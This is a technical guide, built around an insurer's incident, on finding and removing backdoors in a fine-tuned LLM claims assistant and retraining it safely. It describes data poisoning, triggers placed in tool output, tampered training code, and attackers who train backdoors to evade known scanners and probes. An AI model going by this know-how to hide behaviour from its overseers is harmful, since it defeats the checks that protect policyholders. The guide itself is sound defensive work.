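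Neither version of step 4 would detect a backdoor that changes a claims deadline, because it wouldn't make the answers to unrelated questions alike or affect code. The insurer would have to write its own test, for example by counting wrong deadlines in the answers to 200 questions about claims. It would also need tests for other harms the intruder might have wanted, such as wrongly approved payments or leaked policy details.

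Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of trigger, including those that developers plant so they can later prove a model is theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed phrases, so their results provide little evidence about triggers that depend on context.

When the new scanner's developers tested two earlier scanners, both caught fewer backdoors than their original papers had claimed. The new scanner may also do worse once other people test it on models they poisoned themselves.

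### Inspecting the model's internal activity

A backdoor that leaves no readable trace in the weights may still show up in the activations when it goes off. One way to look for this is with a probe. To build one, the team writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a question about whether the model is doing something harmful, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. It subtracts the average activations for "no" from those for "yes". The result is a list of numbers d, and the score for a new message with activations a is

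score = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on deliberately backdoored models in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a message that would set off the backdoor higher than a harmless one in more than 99% of pairs. The probes worked even when the texts used to build them didn't contain the trigger.

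Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders don't have. Defenders can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a message contains the trigger. The probe is therefore better suited to checking real messages than to ruling out a backdoor in a model that isn't in use.

The insurer has the 200,000 real messages that version 7 has answered. If the intruder or an accomplice ever used the trigger, it is probably among them. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages, a probe would pick out about 2,000, which staff could read in some 170 hours, starting with the highest scores. Only about 100,000 messages survive from version 6, covering its last ten days in use, because the logs begin 30 days ago and version 7 replaced it 20 days ago. The team can also run version 7's messages through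 version 6, in case the intruder used one trigger for both.

A probe that is highly accurate in an experiment may be less accurate on an unfamiliar backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known probe. Probes were also unreliable in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

Finding activity that accompanies a trigger also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to study backdoors that make a model switch languages. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but suppressing them rarely stopped the switch. Suppressing other features, found in the running total that each layer adds to, could stop it. A team that disables a feature should therefore test whether the behaviour has stopped.

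It helps that the team already knows one of version 7's bad behaviours. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known behaviour to find an unknown trigger. The triggers they studied were based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than on an arbitrary string. They first found changes to the activations that made the model misbehave without the trigger, then tried to work out what those changes meant. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

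### Testing likely triggers

Anyone who can send the model messages can test triggers, and the earlier checks and the investigation should supply a list of candidates. For the insurer, it could include:

- strings that the scanner ranked highly, even if none passed its threshold;
- phrases in training conversations that differ from the logged originals;
- unusual words in messages that received a bad answer;
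- names, codes and phrases found in the intruder's files;
- future dates, since a backdoor may wait for one.

A guess at the trigger doesn't always have to be exact to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But this varies between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor so that only the exact trigger activates it.

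When a model reads several kinds of text, where a candidate trigger appears can still matter. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, some triggers came from a tool's output rather than from the user. The team should therefore also test candidates in retrieved articles, attachments and tool results, with the real tools disconnected.

Suppose the team has 500 candidates and puts each into 20 claims questions. That takes 10,000 answers, as many as the assistant normally gives in a day. Version 6 gave a wrong deadline in 4 of 800 replays, so a candidate that produces two or more wrong answers out of 20 is worth testing again with new questions. Chance alone would produce about two such candidates among the 500, and the second test can rule those out. Version 7 is harder to test for this fault because it is already wrong about 19% of the time. A trigger that raised the rate to 30% could easily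 go unnoticed in 20 questions.

A list of phrases cannot cover a trigger like the one Lamerton and Roger used, which depended on the user's views and on who would benefit. The team can instead write whole conversations about plausible targets, such as a particular repair company that might profit from biased advice, but these test only the team's own guesses about the attacker's motives.

### What a clean scan is worth

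Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that someone tampered with a model. A scan flags 80% of tampered models (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of clean ones (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models.

| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Passed | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Of the 800 models that pass the scan, 40 have been tampered with, so a clean result lowers the chance of tampering from 20% to 5%. A 5% chance is still high for a model that advises policyholders on their claims. A flagged model has an 80% chance of having been tampered with.

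The result after a clean scan depends heavily on sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Chance of tampering after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% |

At 5% sensitivity, the scan flags tampered and clean models equally often, so its result tells the team nothing.

A second scan helps if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Two clean results from fully independent scans with these error rates would reduce the chance to about 1%. But two scanners that both look for a memorised phrase would probably miss the same backdoors, so the second result would add little. Comparing weights and searching for triggers is a better combination, because comparing weights is suited to direct edits and searching for triggers is suited to poisoned training.

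### An attacker who designs around the scanner

Researchers measure a scanner's sensitivity by making backdoored models and counting how many it catches, so the figure describes how well it catches backdoors like the ones they made. As Kirkwood says of Lazarus, catching experimental modifications doesn't establish that a scanner can reliably detect backdoors made by an attacker who designs around it.

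An attacker who can run the same scanner as the defender can test backdoored models and release only one that passes. Suppose the scanner catches 80% of attempts, independently of one another. The chance that at least one passes is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. The scanner detects none of the models that such an attacker releases, even though its sensitivity in the laboratory is still 80%.

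Researchers should test against attackers who adapt, but the results cover only the adaptations they thought of. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues also rules out an efficient scanner that catches every possible backdoor in every kind of model. So nobody can give one sensitivity figure that holds for all attackers.

The defender has an advantage in an incident like the insurer's, because the intruder had to finish altering version 7 before the team froze the registry and could test it only against scanners that existed then. The team can keep the file and scan it again whenever a new method appears. It can also use private tests, such as its own questions about claims, which an outsider couldn't have practised on. An attacker who only stole a credential may not have checked whether the changes could be detected.

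### Checking versions 6 and 7

Version 6 matches its signed hash, so the main danger is that someone tampered with its training conversations or training code. Suppose the team puts the chance of that at 20%, then compares version 6 with the publisher's model and finds small, widespread changes with no neuron standing out. Both clean fine-tuning and poisoned training would produce this pattern, so the comparison should barely change the estimate.

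The team then runs Microsoft's scanner, with its own test for wrong deadlines added to step 4, and finds nothing. If the scanner's sensitivity were 80%, as it was on the 15 models of this size, the chance of tampering would fall to 5%. But half the examples in those models' training data were poisoned. With a much smaller share in the insurer's data, sensitivity could be 50% or lower, and the chance of tampering would then be 12% or more. An honest report to managers would give a range of 5% to 20% and explain that most of the uncertainty is about the scanner's sensitivity.

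Version 7 is more likely than version 6 to have been tampered with, because the intruder had write access during its training and it has an unexplained fault. If the team puts the chance of tampering at 60%, a clean result from a scan with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would lower that chance to 24%. This is still higher than the estimate for version 6 before it was scanned.

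## Rolling back, repairing or retraining the model

Even after the scans, the insurer can't vouch for version 6 or 7. It can go back to an earlier version, repair a suspect one or train a new one. The choice depends first on how long the intruder had access.

### Setting the start of the exposure window

The exposure window should start at the latest moment when the team can show that the intruder did not have access, because anything that happened after that is open to doubt. The intruder's first known login, 30 days ago, is a poor start date because the logs also begin then and would not show an earlier login.

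The intruder logged in on the first day of the logs, which suggests that the break-in happened earlier. At the intruder's usual rate, someone already inside had about a 33% chance of logging in that day. If the intruder had instead first broken in on a random day covered by the logs, the chance of it being the first day would be 1 in 30. The first-day login is therefore about ten times as likely if the intruder was already inside.

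To find a better date, the team needs older records that the intruder couldn't change, such as:

- the date when someone last changed the stolen credential, because a copy stolen before then would have stopped working;
- login summaries or bills from the cloud provider;
- offline backups of the training store, which the team can compare with its present contents;
- dates in the intruder's own files.

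Suppose a separate identity system shows that an engineer last changed the credential 95 days ago. The window then covers the training of versions 5, 6 and 7, which are all the versions the insurer has kept. If the engineer had changed it 60 days ago, version 5 would have fallen outside the window. Even a 95-day window may be too short, because the intruder may have used another credential before this one. If the team finds no record of when the credential was last changed, it should start the window on the day the training store went into service.

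Different parts of the system can have different windows. The signed hash can reveal changes to version 6's file, but not to the conversations the model was trained on. If the insurer had also signed a hash of each conversation every night and kept the hashes elsewhere, the team could date any later change to within a day.

### What each choice costs

| Choice | Time and cost for the insurer | What has to be true |
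|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Under an hour, plus the loss of newer training | Nobody tampered with that version or its training |
| Repair the suspect version | Hours of computing and days of testing | The team knows the trigger or the attacker's aim, and can tell whether the repair worked |
| Retrain from a trusted copy | About an hour of computing, plus hundreds of hours of work on the data | The base model is sound, the data is clean and the original cause is gone |

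Rolling back is the best response to a swapped file if a signed version predates the window. The insurer has no such version. The file labelled "version 5" also lacks a trusted hash, so rolling back to it would replace one doubtful model with another.

Retraining takes far more computing for a company that trains its models from scratch. If the insurer's conversations average 1,000 tokens, one fine-tuning run covers 50 million tokens. A common rule for training from scratch is about 20 tokens per weight, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights. That is 3,200 times as many, so training on the same machines would take more than four months instead of an hour. Such a company has good reason to try a repair first, and much more to gain from one than the insurer does.

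### Why further training can leave a backdoor in place

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect model on good examples, but this may not remove the backdoor. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a backdoored model makes few errors on ordinary examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, training may barely change the weights that respond to it.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model behaved better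 in tests but still had the backdoor.

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker mixed them in can't tell how much clean training would be enough.

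### Repairs that don't need the trigger

Pruning removes parts of the model that seem to contribute little. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that targets neurons that barely activate on clean text, since they may respond only to a backdoor's trigger. However, these neurons may also handle rare but legitimate questions, and the method can miss a backdoor that uses neurons ordinary text also activates.

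Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared several repairs on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a random string, imitated Shakespeare or followed a certain sentence pattern. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse a harmful request with the trigger.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern |
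|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The researchers had planted the backdoors with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They pruned the adapter by setting the smallest half of its weights to zero. CROW fine-tunes the model while penalising abrupt changes in its activations from one layer to the next. BEEAR finds disturbances inside the model that bring out bad answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. BEEAR's best result was against the random string, but there it also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

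In the researchers' own method, the dummy backdoor, the defender plants a second backdoor with the same aim as the attacker's but a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because both work through similar changes inside the model. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, and triggers of different types shifted them in fairly similar directions.

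The method also worked on versions of Qwen and Mistral with about 7 billion weights, though Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Part of the improvement may come from models refusing more harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. One Qwen model answered 23% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger before the repair and 1% afterwards. This broader refusal can't explain all of the improvement, since ordinary training on refusals worked much less well.

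However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Iwahana and colleagues found that using a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that makes it answer harmful requests. They didn't test backdoors designed to resist the method. The insurer doesn't know whether version 6 has a backdoor, let alone its trigger or aim.

Other methods dilute the suspect weights with clean ones. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect model. The team doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger or aim, but merging changes the whole model, and the team still has to check whether the backdoor is gone.

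A repair should also do no harm to a model that never had a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) applied its method, ProtoPurify, to clean fine-tuned models and reports that they remained as useful as before. ProtoPurify learns what backdoors look like from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model's weights that resemble them. It therefore depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling those examples.

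### Repairs that use a known trigger

If the team knows the trigger, it can try unlearning, which means training the model to lose a particular behaviour. The team adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers.

It can also edit the weights directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction b, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit changes the weights W that produce a layer's output to

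W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

so that the layer can no longer add anything in that direction. For example, if b is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer's output is (5, 10), the amount in the backdoor's direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which contains nothing in that direction.

This simple edit also weakens the model's refusals, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The researchers' full method, NEEDLE, leaves the main refusal directions nearly unchanged and raised the rate by about 6 points.

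Across six attacks on each model, NEEDLE cut the average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5% on Qwen3-4B. The models lost less than 1% of their general ability on average. CROW also cut Gemma's rate, to 5%, but the model lost nearly 15% of its general ability.

Plain unlearning worked better in most tests than its average suggests. In the eight tests where the backdoor produced an insult or a refusal, it succeeded at most 1% of the time after unlearning and up to 15.5% of the time after NEEDLE. In the other four, where the backdoor inserted a secret key into computer code, it still succeeded at least 84% of the time after unlearning, but never after NEEDLE. The unlearning examples were general instructions, whereas this backdoor worked on coding requests. A team that knows a trigger should therefore use unlearning examples that resemble the requests the attacker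 targeted, which for the insurer are claims questions.

Kim and colleagues assume that someone else has already found the trigger, but the insurer hasn't found it. The insurer could train version 7 to give the right deadline, though this would fix only the fault that a policyholder happened to report.

### Why retraining can bring the fault back

Retraining from a trusted copy avoids having to find a backdoor in the old weights, but the new model will learn the same behaviour if the cause is still there. The most obvious cause is poisoned data. Tampered training code is easier to overlook, and clean data doesn't protect against it. In *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe an attack in which malicious code creates poisoned examples during training, so inspecting the stored training data wouldn't reveal them. They add that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive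 when someone adapts the model to a new task, so the cause may also be in the base model.

The main experiments by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggest that a team that can't find all the poisoned examples shouldn't rely on diluting them with clean ones. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, including the largest, where they made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

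Those experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

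The insurer should therefore judge a data check by how many poisoned conversations it leaves behind, not by the percentage it removes. A check that finds 95% of them would miss two or three if the intruder had poisoned 50, but 20 if the intruder had poisoned 400. In most of the attacks that Gao, Quan and colleagues traced, 20 poisoned files were enough. Since nobody knows how many conversations the intruder changed, a check that misses 5% is not good enough for this training store.

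### Traits that pass through a model's own answers

The team set aside the 12,000 conversations for version 8 in case version 7's answers, even correct ones, pass on something harmful.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they named subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second model on the sequences. The second model still sometimes came to prefer cats.

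Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning in open-weight models depends on narrow conditions. It appeared only with LoRA adapters of a suitable size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

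Calling the effect an "artifact" may still be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. Also, Nief and colleagues studied preferences for things such as animals and trees, not backdoors.

The insurer's risk is probably small if it trains all the weights, since the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues did so. But its assistant uses the same system prompt in training and in service, the condition that favoured the effect. Leaving out the 12,000 conversations is an easy precaution.

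### Limiting how much has to be redone

A company that expects to remove training data later can organise its training to make that easier. The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The company divides its data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. To answer a question, it combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. If one training example turns out to be poisoned, the company needs to retrain only the model that learned from that example's shard. It also feeds in each shard a slice at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice, so that retraining can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the poisoned example was used.

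With ten shards, removing one example means redoing at most a tenth of the work. A training run of four months would become one of less than two weeks. But poisoned examples may be in several shards. If k of them fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

With ten shards, the expected number that need retraining is 1 for one poisoned example, 4.1 for five and 9.95 for 50. So if the intruder had scattered 50 poisoned conversations, SISA would save the insurer almost no retraining. Grouping conversations into shards by the day they entered the store would help if the intruder had added the poisoned ones on only a few days.

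SISA also works better for classifiers than for chat assistants. Its models can vote when they are choosing between "approve" and "refuse", but ten assistants will rarely write the same sentence, and running all ten takes about ten times as much computation as running one. SISA removes only the examples that someone has identified. The insurer doesn't need it because its training run takes an hour.

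### What else to rebuild

A new model can pick up problems from any part of the system around it, so the insurer should rebuild those parts before training version 8.

| Part | Clean source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A copy from before the window, plus any later changes that an engineer has reviewed; fresh downloads of outside libraries | Tampered code can poison clean data |
| Tokenizer and settings | The publisher's signed release | Changing either can change the answers |
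| Adapters | None: discard them and train again | An old adapter can carry a backdoor into a clean model |
| Retrieval store | A backup, with staff checking every later change | A false article would mislead any model |
| System prompt | The text that managers approved | An edit may be short and easy to miss |
| Evaluation sets | New questions and answers based on the policy documents | An intruder may have changed the expected answers |

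The evaluation sets need particularly careful checking. If someone changed the deadline in an expected answer from 60 days to 30, a model tampered with to answer 30 would pass the test and a sound one would fail.

Deleting a false article from the retrieval store may not be enough either. Many search systems find documents through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning, and CoSAI recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data. Everything listed as derived from version 7 also needs to be redone. For example, the complaints model should be retrained from the publisher's weights, and staff should rewrite the help articles they produced with version 7.

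### The insurer's decision

The insurer permanently withdraws version 7 but keeps the file as evidence. It downloads the publisher's original model again, verifies its signature and trains version 8 from it.

The team can't use the training store, because all the conversations in it date from the exposure window. The assistant's logs are a better source, since the attacker couldn't change them with the stolen credential. The team picks 5,000 policyholders' questions from the logs, and staff write the answers from the policy documents. At five minutes each, this takes about 417 hours, or slightly more than a week for ten people. Staff-written answers also offer some protection against an unknown trigger. If one of the questions contains the trigger, training on the staff's answer teaches the model to answer correctly even when the trigger is present.

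The insurer will train version 8 on a tenth as many conversations as it used for earlier versions, so the model may handle unusual claims less well. That is a reasonable tradeoff for training data whose origin the insurer can show. The insurer can add more conversations in later versions.

Policyholders still need answers in the meantime. The safest model available is the publisher's original, which the intruder never touched. Suppose staff mark 1,000 of its answers to general questions and find 12% wrong, compared with 3% for version 6. With staff taking the one question in ten that concerns a claim decision, the assistant answers about 9,000 a day. The original model would get about 1,080 of these wrong and version 6 about 270, so using the original would mean about 800 more wrong answers a day to avoid a 5% to 20% chance that someone had tampered with version 6.

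If version 6 could approve payments, that chance would still be too high. Without tools, an attacker who knew a trigger could get little from it except misleading text. The insurer can therefore use version 6 for now, on these conditions:

- It has no tools and no access to customers' records.
- Ordinary software takes every deadline and amount from the policy database, so the model never supplies them.
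- The retrieval store contains no articles that staff wrote with version 7.
- Staff review any answer that recommends a particular company.
- The arrangement ends after 30 days, even if version 8 isn't ready.

The recommendations need review because the trigger may be an ordinary phrase that honest policyholders could use. The arrangement has a time limit because temporary arrangements that work tend to become permanent. If version 8 is late, managers should have to decide again.

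### Acceptance tests

The team should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and someone other than the engineers who trained version 8 should judge those results.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Replay the policyholder's message 200 times | At most 5 wrong deadlines |
| Ask 3,000 new claims questions | No answer that could cost someone a valid claim |
| Put each of the 500 candidate triggers into 20 questions | No candidate that raises the error rate again in a second test |
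| Compare the weights with the publisher's | No small group of neurons with unusually large changes |
| Try every tool in an isolated copy | No action beyond what the user was allowed to request |
| Mark 1,000 general answers | At most 5% wrong |

The pass mark should allow for chance. If version 8 gives a wrong deadline as rarely as version 6 did, about 0.5% of the time, it should make about one such error in 200 replays and will almost never make more than five. A model as bad as version 7 would make about 38. But if the pass mark allows up to five errors, a model with a 5% error rate would still pass about 6% of the time, so the team should run more replays if a 5% error rate would be unacceptable.

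The team should check that the tests work before relying on them. It should first run them on version 7, and if version 7 passes the replay test, something is wrong with the setup. The team can also have a colleague plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of version 8 and see whether the testers find it. If they don't, the team should have less confidence in a clean result on the real model.

### Returning the assistant to service

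CoSAI recommends a gradual return, with managers approving the main steps.

| Stage | Who uses version 8 | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff, who treat its answers as drafts | Staff check all of the first 3,000 answers |
| 2 | One policyholder in ten, without tools | Staff read 200 answers a day for 15 days |
| 3 | All policyholders, without tools | The same |
| 4 | All policyholders, with tools returning one at a time and payments last | A person approves each action at first |

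Reviewers check 3,000 answers in each of the first three stages, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing a serious fault that affects one answer in 1,000. Reading 200 answers takes about 17 hours, so checking that many each day takes two people.

A backdoor could still get through these stages if nobody used its trigger, so the insurer needs to keep monitoring the model after the last stage. A program can compare every deadline and amount in the assistant's answers with the policy database, which would have caught version 7's error on the first day. The servers should compute the hash of the weights each time they load them, and stop if it doesn't match the signed hash. The insurer should also keep its logs for at least a year.

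The insurer should keep version 6 in storage and staff ready to take over again, so that it has a fallback the same day if version 8 has to come out of service.

### Putting the remaining doubt in writing

Before version 8 answers any policyholders, the team should give managers a short written statement of what it still doesn't know. For the insurer, it could contain the following:

- **Established.** Version 8 comes from the publisher's signed weights and from 5,000 answers that staff wrote. It passed all six acceptance tests.
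- **Unknown.** The team doesn't know when the intruder first got in, whether anyone poisoned the conversations behind version 6, or whether anyone copied the model before the logs begin.
- **Assumed.** The publisher's model has no backdoor, and nobody changed the assistant's logs. The insurer has no independent proof of either.
- **Reasons to reopen the case.** These include a possible trigger in the intruder's files, a warning from the publisher, a new scanner that flags version 6 or 8, and a second unexplained complaint.
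- **Review date.** The team will scan the stored versions again in six months.

The manager who signs the statement should have the authority to keep the assistant offline. An engineer who has spent three weeks rebuilding it while 10,000 questions a day are waiting is in a poor position to decide how much doubt is acceptable.
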